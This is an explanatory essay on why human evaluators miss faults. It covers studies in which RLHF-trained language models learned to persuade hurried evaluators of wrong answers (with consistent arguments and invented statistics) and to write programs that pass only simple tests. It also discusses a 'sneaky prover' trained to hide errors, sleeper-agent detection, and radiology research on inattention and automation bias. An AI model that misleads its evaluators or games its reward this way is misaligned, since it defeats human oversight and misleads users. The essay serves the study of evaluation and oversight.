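- For one question-answering run, the reward model learned from people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY texts. Researchers had collected these for a study of debate and had set no time limit.
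- For the other question-answering run, the reward model learned from votes on Arena.
- For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model. A program earned the full reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and nothing otherwise.

Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, evaluated the answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well evaluated the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, but dropped the others after a training phase, for example because they agreed blindly with the model or submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's. For each answer they judged, evaluators earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 problems per task,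 without knowing which model had produced them, and no evaluator saw the same problem twice.

### Higher approval without more right answers

RLHF raised approval in all three runs, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also made more mistakes:

| Training run | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
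| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column shows the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rates before and after training cover the same problems.

An evaluator who tossed a coin would accept half of the wrong answers. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators accepted 65% and 70% of them, so they would have done better on these answers by ignoring the argument and guessing. The parts they read pushed them towards the wrong answer, whereas a log reader who misses the warnings is only undecided.

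Differences in the arguments may explain how this happened. When the initial model defended a wrong answer, it often contradicted itself, for instance by arguing for option A and then concluding with option B. An evaluator could notice that without checking the story. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent, and an evaluator could often find the remaining faults, such as misleadingly selected quotations, only by checking the story. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

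As with the installation log, approval minus correctness is the share of outputs wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly rejected. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so if we assume correctness did not change, we can work out how many of the new errors were of each kind. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly every new error was a wrong program that an evaluator accepted, a clear case of deceptive inflation. In the run with untimed judgments, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval by only 6.0. About 10.8 points of the increase in errors were wrong answers accepted, and the other 4.8 were right answers rejected. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection, so some of the 4.8 points may come from evaluators who could not decide.

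Evaluators made more errors after RLHF even though they put in at least as much effort. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering runs and for 90% in programming, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

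Evaluators also reported how confident they were. After RLHF, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while for wrong programs the increase was mainly at 75%. The pay scheme makes these figures hard to interpret. At 100% confidence, a correct verdict on a program earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75%, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. An evaluator with no idea whether the program worked could expect to earn an average of $5 by reporting 100% confidence, $3 by reporting 75%, and $2 by honestly answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues had wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence levels as probabilities.

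### How a wrong program passes the tests

Wen and colleagues based the programming reward on how evaluators check programs. In a pilot study, they found that people mostly ran a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, without large numbers or long strings. To find similar tests in APPS, they chose the two that the initial model's attempts passed most often. The resulting reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63). The full set of APPS tests, which defines correctness, had a lower correlation with the verdicts, at 0.49.

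A program that passes the two simple tests earns the full reward even if it fails the other 32. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write programs that handle small, ordinary inputs, whether or not they handle anything else. The evaluators in the final study wrote their own tests, which were not used in training but were similarly simple. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of these tests, while those from the initial model typically failed the first one.

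In one of the paper's examples, the trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests but all three of the evaluator's. If the evaluator had drawn three tests at random from the APPS set, the program would have had about a 3% chance of passing all three. A program's behaviour on every possible input is like a very long log, and the evaluators all checked the same easy part of it, just as the ten people all started reading at line 1.

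The initial model's program for that problem was also wrong, though it passed 58.1% of the APPS tests. Its structure was clear enough that an evaluator could see, without running it, that it missed a condition. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made evaluators depend more on their tests. These programs also contained fewer of the obvious risks that evaluators look for first, such as code that reads past the end of a list.

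To check the role of the reward, Wen and colleagues trained more models, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Evaluators judged 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than in the main runs. The flawed reward therefore seems to account for most of the increase in false positives in the main runs.

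Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built a detector, or probe, by comparing a model's activity on "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether it was a helpful AI. The probe scored 99.3%, where guessing gives 50%, on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network to the probe and tuned it, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. This may be because a sleeper agent has to detect the trigger internally to respond to it, while a model that has learned to write programs that pass simple tests may contain no comparable signal that a particular program is wrong.

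### How much of this is due to time?

No group of evaluators had a different time limit, so the experiment can't separate lack of time from lack of understanding. For the reading questions, a comparison with QuALITY gives a rough idea of how much the time limit mattered. QuALITY's annotators, who had no limit, were wrong 8.8% of the time with four options. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time with only two options, even before RLHF. They were different people and also saw a model's argument, but the difference is so large that the three-minute limit probably accounts for much of it.

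The programming task has no such comparison. The evaluators used more than nine of their ten minutes, so more time might have helped, but an unfamiliar algorithm can be hard to follow even with plenty of time. Giving some evaluators an hour with the same programs would have helped to show whether more time made a difference.

The time limit also applied only when people evaluated the finished models. One reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and the run that used it produced the largest rise in evaluators' errors. A model can evidently learn to mislead hurried readers without training on hurried judgments, though an odd feature of the training may explain this result.

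### A reward model that never received the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models never received the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not check it against the story. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, roughly 9% of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened stories, and in 86% to 89% of cases it judged that they lacked enough information to settle the question.

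Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the main thing left to reward was sounding plausible. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time and supplied an argument for it.

In the question-answering experiment, only the final evaluation involves effective partial observability, because the people judging the answers had the whole story but too little time to check it. The training shows what happens when a judge has nothing to check an argument against, which is ordinary missing information, since the reward model was not given the story.

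Wen and colleagues answered in a section of Chandna and colleagues' post. They said they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people without enough time to check a long article. They also said that shortening texts is common in popular training software, and that many companies may still have to do it because they lack the computing power of the leading laboratories.

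A reward model without the story is a worse judge than the hurried people it is meant to imitate. The QuALITY annotators did much better than chance with only 40 seconds. An evaluator with three minutes can look up a quotation and mark the argument down if it isn't in the story, whereas the reward model can't penalise even an invented quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier debate study, which Wen and colleagues cited as a precedent, gave its judges other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

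Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run that used Arena votes, but gave the full story to both models. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, had the model reason before it answered, and told the reward model to judge whether the argument was correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original run, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld and shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompts also made a difference.

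The results cover only one of the three runs. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not test whether readers with three minutes would notice when the model was wrong, as it still was 28% of the time. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

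The critique is about how the wrong answers came about, so it does not change the finding that people with the whole story and three minutes accepted about two thirds of them. The programming result is also less open to this critique, because its reward did not depend on a missing text. Chandna and colleagues did find that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

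The run with Llama 3.1 also suggests that stronger models, which can more often get their reward by being right, would benefit less from merely sounding right. If so, the danger would be greatest in tasks that are hard for the model and slow for a person to check. Redwood Research's impression of recent systems is consistent with this, but neither source measured how well timed evaluators do with a current model.

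### Training for solutions that are quick to check

A developer can try to produce outputs that take less time to check instead of giving evaluators more time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They call an output legible if a person can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

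They first showed that a model rewarded only for the right final answer became very good at the problems, but its solutions became harder to follow. The solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than they judged the initial model's solutions. Training on true correctness had avoided most of the rise in false positives in Wen and colleagues' study, but that does not mean people can tell when such a model is right.

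Kirchner and colleagues' alternative uses a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller model, the verifier, to score them. The prover should write solutions that convince the verifier, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions would all be correct and the verifier would accept them, and no prover of the same kind could get the verifier to accept a wrong one. In practice, the researchers aimed to approximate this ideal.

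Training goes in rounds. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using a balanced mixture from the initial prover and those of earlier rounds. The prover then learns to earn high scores from that verifier. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

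A solution suits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Under the last line, even a correct solution from the helpful prover earns −1 if the verifier rates it no more convincing than average. In the next round, the verifier trains on the latest tricks, so the sneaky prover needs subtler ones.

People took no part in this training, so the human test measured whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, Kirchner and colleagues had 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, again made with a limit of 45 seconds. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the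 initial model's, and it solved substantially more problems.

But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think it may be avoidable, because their method makes the model use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Instead, one model could solve the problem without restrictions, and a second could turn the result into a readable proof.

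The sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to find. In a solution from a late round, two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Everything else follows correctly from that error. The solution is roughly 250 words long, a minute's reading at the speed assumed above, so a hurried reader might never repeat the division. Contractors caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, but this result comes from a flawed pilot with only ten people and a one-minute limit. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

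Like Wen and colleagues, Kirchner and colleagues kept the time limit fixed in their main test. They compared different solutions under that limit, and people's accuracy depended on how the solutions were written. For a developer who can't give evaluators more time, that comparison is more useful than one between time limits. But the method requires a known right answer to every training problem, and a thousand-line log has no final answer to check against a key. The researchers also tested it only on short maths problems with standard solutions.

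Stronger provers could also be a problem. Training worked similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak for the job. If so, developers would have to enlarge the verifier as provers improve, and the solutions that satisfy it may eventually take a person more than 45 seconds to check.

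## Radiologists who have the whole image

A radiologist has years of training and the complete image, which, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, stays on the screen until the radiologist chooses to move on. Radiologists still miss things that they can see easily once someone points them out. Their mistakes therefore help to distinguish a lack of attention from a lack of time or understanding.

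### A gorilla in the lungs

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Only four radiologists and none of the untrained people who did the same task noticed it, according to *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*. All 24 radiologists could see the gorilla when the researchers showed them the image afterwards.

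An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. Of the 20 who missed the gorilla, 12 had looked straight at it, so it is hard to blame their misses on a shortage of time.

Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, a video by Simons and Chabris, many viewers who are counting a basketball team's passes don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Experience may help, because skilled basketball players were more likely to notice the gorilla. But in a later survey, only 34 of 699 clinicians reported a gorilla in a medical image, and *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found little difference by experience.

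People can look straight at something without noticing it, so even an eye tracker's log of the lines an evaluator looked at gives only an upper limit on what they took in.

An evaluator with a checklist is in much the same position as the radiologists, whose job was to find nodules and who were arguably right to ignore a gorilla. But a serious fault may not be on the evaluator's list. *How did I miss that?* imitates this situation with volunteers who searched for specific objects and also for anything in certain broad categories. When the broadly defined targets were the rarer kind, the volunteers missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones.

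### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers do an artificial version of baggage screening, searching for tools among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. When half of the displays contained a target, people missed about 7% of the targets. When only 1% did, they missed about 30%, according to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. This is called the prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

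Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the effect also occurs among specialists at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an added case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

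| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the laboratory, 50% with cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases called suspicious | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. So the images contained signs of all 15 cancers, and the signs of those seven were not especially hard to find.

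The settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything. The researchers could not vary prevalence within a single setting, because a clinic where half the patients had cancer would have made everyone suspicious, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of healthy cases.

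The effect has two main explanations, and only one of them involves seeing less. People who rarely find anything may stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes many misses of rare targets to this, and notes that radiologists' eyes never reached the area around the cancer in over a third of their misses. Stopping early is effective partial observability in a literal sense, because part of the image goes unseen. But people may also see a doubtful spot and require stronger evidence before calling it cancer, because doubtful spots usually turn out to be harmless. In that case they see as much of the image as they would if cancers were common.

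A rough calculation suggests that a change of standard explains only part of Evans and colleagues' result. The usual statistical model assumes that the evidence for cancer follows one bell curve for healthy cases and another of the same width for cancers, and that the reader reports everything above some threshold. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to about 17%, but the observed miss rate was 30%. Shorter or less thorough searches could account for the rest. However, the figures are uncertain because there were only 50 images of each kind, and the fall in false alarms was not statistically significant.

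The effect also depends on the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. In some laboratory tasks, people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button too soon, and they can catch the mistake if they are allowed to correct their last answer.

### One serious fault in a hundred outputs

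The error rates in these experiments give an idea of what could happen when evaluators check AI outputs, although none of the experiments tested that. Suppose an evaluator checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 have a serious fault, and makes errors at the same rates as the radiologists in the clinic. The evaluator catches 70 of the faulty outputs, accepts the other 30, and rejects 1,980 good ones. Of the 7,950 accepted outputs, about 0.38% are faulty, compared with 1% before the check.

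A developer might first have tested this evaluator on a batch in which half of the outputs were faulty. The miss rate in that test would have been 12%, so the developer would expect 12 faults to get through rather than 30. Overall accuracy would be even more misleading, because the evaluator is right about 80% of the time, while someone who approved everything without reading it would catch no faults and still be right 99% of the time.

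The prevalence effect also partly offsets the benefit of a better model. If training reduced the share of faulty outputs from 50% to 1%, the model would produce 50 times fewer of them. But if the evaluator's miss rate rose from 12% to 30%, the number of faulty outputs accepted would fall only twentyfold, from 600 in 10,000 outputs to 30.

Any particular kind of fault is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, an evaluator who sees a wrong date every day may still miss the one output in a thousand that deletes a backup.

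### When an AI has already given its opinion

Radiologists increasingly read images alongside software that marks suspicious areas or suggests a rating. This can produce automation bias, a tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

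| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so part of each gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of brain scans. False AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, but did not change it for very experienced readers. Each group did only 30 readings in each condition.

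A more recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it.

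On those 14 cases, the readers' eyes also settled on fewer points, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47. That drop is only about 6%, while detection fell by almost half, so looking at fewer points probably explains only part of the loss. The readers may also have taken the lack of a mark on a doubtful area as evidence that it was harmless. An evaluator faced the same problem with the installation log, which contained nothing about CUDA, but the readers here could check the unmarked area in the image.

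Wrong marks on healthy tissue did less harm. On healthy cases that the system had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. They apparently dismissed many of the marks, though the marks slowed their reading. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. All ten readers did the unaided round first, and the test was designed so that the system missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the experiment cannot show how often AI would mislead readers in ordinary screening.

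Sometimes a radiologist reads the image correctly and follows the AI anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists received wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorized the image correctly, they still changed their plan for the patient to fit the estimate. More time with the image would not address this, because they had already read it correctly.

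### When assistance improves reading

AI support can also make readers better. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women with and without AI; half of the women had cancer. The radiologists' AUC, the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, was 4% higher with AI (Hall, 2025). The benefit was modest, since the shares of cancers found and healthy cases cleared did not differ significantly.

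Total reading time did not change either, but the readers divided it differently. They looked longer at suspicious areas that the AI had marked and less at the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is a good use of attention only if the cancer is in a marked area.

A week after the journal *Radiology* published the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, it published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares the two studies and argues that hospitals should evaluate the reader and the AI as a pair. The results are compatible, since Taib and colleagues' main finding concerns cancers that the AI missed. Whether AI assistance helps overall depends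 on how often the AI misses cancers and how much of the unmarked image the reader still searches.

### Fifty-five seconds, right or wrong

The same questions arise when people with no special training check an AI's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a value attributed to an AI, and had to say whether the value was correct. The table and the rules for reading it were both on the screen. The researchers had written the values themselves to control the errors.

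People caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules to find. On one table, the AI's suggestion was right for a technical reason, and only 21% accepted it. Automation bias cannot explain that result, because those who got it wrong had rejected the AI's answer. People seem to have missed the slips more through inattention and the harder errors more through a lack of understanding.

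Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a chance at a £0.75 bonus, paid to the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. They suggest that people were already trying their best or that the bonus was too small. Requiring workers to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion made them reject fewer, so they let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct suggestions. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of it accepted more wrong suggestions. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused.

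Workers spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they got right and on those they got wrong. A person's total time also did not correlate meaningfully with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower workers were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values.

These findings can all be true because the time an answer takes depends on several things. Suppose a careful worker needs 60 seconds for a plain table and a careless one needs 40, and a confusing table adds 20 seconds for either. A 60-second answer could come from a careful worker on a plain table, who is probably right, or from a careless worker on a confusing one, who is probably wrong. A slow answer can also mean that the worker took a break. A time as short as two seconds rules out a proper check, but a longer time doesn't prove that one took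 place.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven possible remedies for the prevalence effect that Wolfe and other researchers tested. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not improve their detection of rare targets, which suggests that time is not the main problem. Having two people search together did not improve it either. The only remedy that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people after each answer whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. In another experiment, showing people where they had looked did not help. A paper from January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, still describes the effect as "particularly stubborn and difficult to mitigate".

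The obvious precaution against automation bias is to judge first and look at the AI's suggestion afterwards. Pesapane calls this the easiest protection available, but his own experiment found little benefit from it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, for which the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Readers followed a wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct rating to match a wrong one in 33.9% when they saw it after making their own judgment. Both figures fell to about 17% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but the readers always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed. Judging first still leaves a record of what people thought before they saw the suggestion, which a developer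 can use to measure the AI's influence.

Evans and colleagues inserted known cases and propose doing so as a routine audit. A developer could measure an evaluator's miss rate the same way, by mixing outputs with known faults into the evaluator's normal work. Fifty inserted faults would measure a miss rate of 30% to within about 13 percentage points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from a miss rate of 5%. The inserted faults need to look like real ones and be few enough that evaluators don't change how they work.

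Using inserted cases to keep evaluators alert is much more expensive. In a batch of 100 outputs with one real fault, a developer would have to add 98 faulty outputs to make half the outputs faulty. That nearly doubles the reading, so the developer could instead pay a second person to read the original batch. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared inserted cases with a second reader and found that the insertions did not produce better detection.

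If two readers each missed 30% of faults independently, and either could reject an output, only 9% of faults would get past both. But if each had a false alarm rate of 20%, they would also reject 36% of the good outputs. The misses would not be fully independent either. In Evans and colleagues' study, every laboratory reader found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so a second reader would have had a good chance of catching those. Each of the other eight got past at least one laboratory reader, even though half of the laboratory cases showed cancer.

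The second reader can also be an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which an AI replaced the second radiologist. The screening service found about as many cancers as before with half as many human readings, but the two readers disagreed more often, and 38% more cases went to arbitration. In the 2026 study itself, the AI read first and a radiologist second. When the first opinion was wrong, the radiologist's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than from a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI reading first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI flagged more healthy cases.

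## Quick votes between two answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right verdict, such as whether a patient had cancer or a program passed its tests. When an evaluator compares two chatbot answers, researchers usually don't know which is better, and the vote is their only evidence. Both answers are on the screen in full, so the evaluator has complete information. But a vote often takes less than a minute, and the choice alone doesn't show how much of them the evaluator took in.

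### How people vote and how long they take

Some votes come from visitors to the Arena site, which was called Chatbot Arena when it collected the votes discussed below. Others come from paid annotators, and a company recruits them, gives them instructions and assigns them a batch of pairs. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), for example, de Langis, Walker and colleagues paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs.

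A few recent studies reported how long each judgment took. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) logged 4,200 judgments by 32 trained annotators, who compared two replies in a conversation. The median was 47 seconds for helpfulness and 48 for harmlessness. The researchers removed pauses of more than 30 seconds, which may have excluded some time that people spent reading without touching the mouse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers who compared pieces of legal work took a median of 1.92 minutes.

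The first of these times is probably too short for a full reading. The conversations in He and colleagues' study came from a public collection by Anthropic. In De Langis and colleagues' sample from the same collection, a conversation and its two replies averaged 356 words, which takes 85 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. If He and colleagues' pairs were about as long, the median annotator had time to read a little over half of the text.

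De Langis and colleagues recorded what people read by blurring all the text on the page except the words under the mouse pointer. People often chose before they finished reading, and the words they skipped were mostly near the ends of the replies. They also skipped more of the reply they rejected, perhaps because they had already decided against it. On average, they were recorded as reading 55% of the words in the replies. Even a careful reader would score well below 100%, because readers spend too little time on words like "the" for them to be counted.

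Skimming did not seem to affect agreement. Pairs of annotators who agreed had covered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the votes. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because annotators who all skip the endings can agree and still miss the same error.

The blurred text may have changed how people read, but a study with ordinary text found a similar pattern. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where online workers looked while they compared answers from two models. The researchers excluded workers who looked at too little of the text. On average, the remaining workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, and some barely read the answer at all.

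### Default, attention and real difference

Wenqian Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* attempts to describe such votes mathematically. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026 that combines theory with a new analysis of two existing datasets.

The theory starts from rational inattention, an idea from economics. People decide how much to find out before they choose, because finding out takes effort. Suppose an evaluator gets some benefit from picking the better answer but pays a cost κ for each unit of information they take in. They will look harder when the choice matters more, and less hard when the relevant evidence is difficult to find. In the standard version of this problem, the best strategy leads to choices with a simple form, which Xing adopts as a working assumption for votes in general:

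$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a vote for A. It is zero for an even split, positive if A is ahead and negative if B is ahead. On the right, Δ is the real difference in quality, meaning what the evaluator would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, determines how strongly that difference affects the vote. In the economic theory it equals 1/κ, so it is small when the evidence takes a lot of effort to find. The default η covers whatever else tilts the choice, such as a habit of picking the longer answer or the one with bullet points.

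The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with no default and a multiplier of 1 for every pair. Under this model, an even split of votes means the two answers are equally good.

Xing's formula allows other explanations. Suppose one answer is better by 4 and would get 98% of the votes at a multiplier of 1. If the difference is a subtle factual error that few people check for, the multiplier might be 0.05, and the better answer would get only 55%. At a multiplier of zero it would get exactly half. This was the case for the evaluators who all stopped at line 100 of the database log and so couldn't see the warnings further down. A default can also cancel out a difference that people did notice. If the better answer leads by 2 at a multiplier of 0.5, but it is short and a preference for length lowers its log-odds by 1, the votes again split evenly.

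Letting people declare a tie doesn't solve this, because people can honestly choose a tie whether the two answers are equally good or they missed an error in one of them.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

If attention only weakened the votes, developers could live with it, because the better answer would still come out ahead. Xing gives an example in which unequal attention puts the wrong answer first. Answers A, B and C have real qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages over both are subtle. With one of the settings that Xing considers, and 100 votes on each pair, the expected results are roughly these:

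| Pair | Real difference | Multiplier | Log-odds | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 to 40 for A |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 to 40 for A |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88 to 12 for B |

The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, and when all pairs have the same number of votes, it ranks the answers by total wins. A has 120 wins, B has 128 and C has 52. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the second-best answer, B, comes first. The model predicts that B would beat A with 53% of the votes, although A won that comparison with 60%.

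B leads because it was obviously better than the weak answer it was compared with. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favor answers like B, whose merits are easy to notice, over answers like A.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer or website shows evaluators each pair. If evaluators compared A with B three times as often as the other pairs, and still voted in the same proportions, the fitted scores would put A first.

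### A test for votes that no ranking can fit

Someone who has only the votes can still detect the problem in this example. If each answer has one score and the log-odds are differences between scores, the log-odds around any closed loop have to add up to zero:

$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

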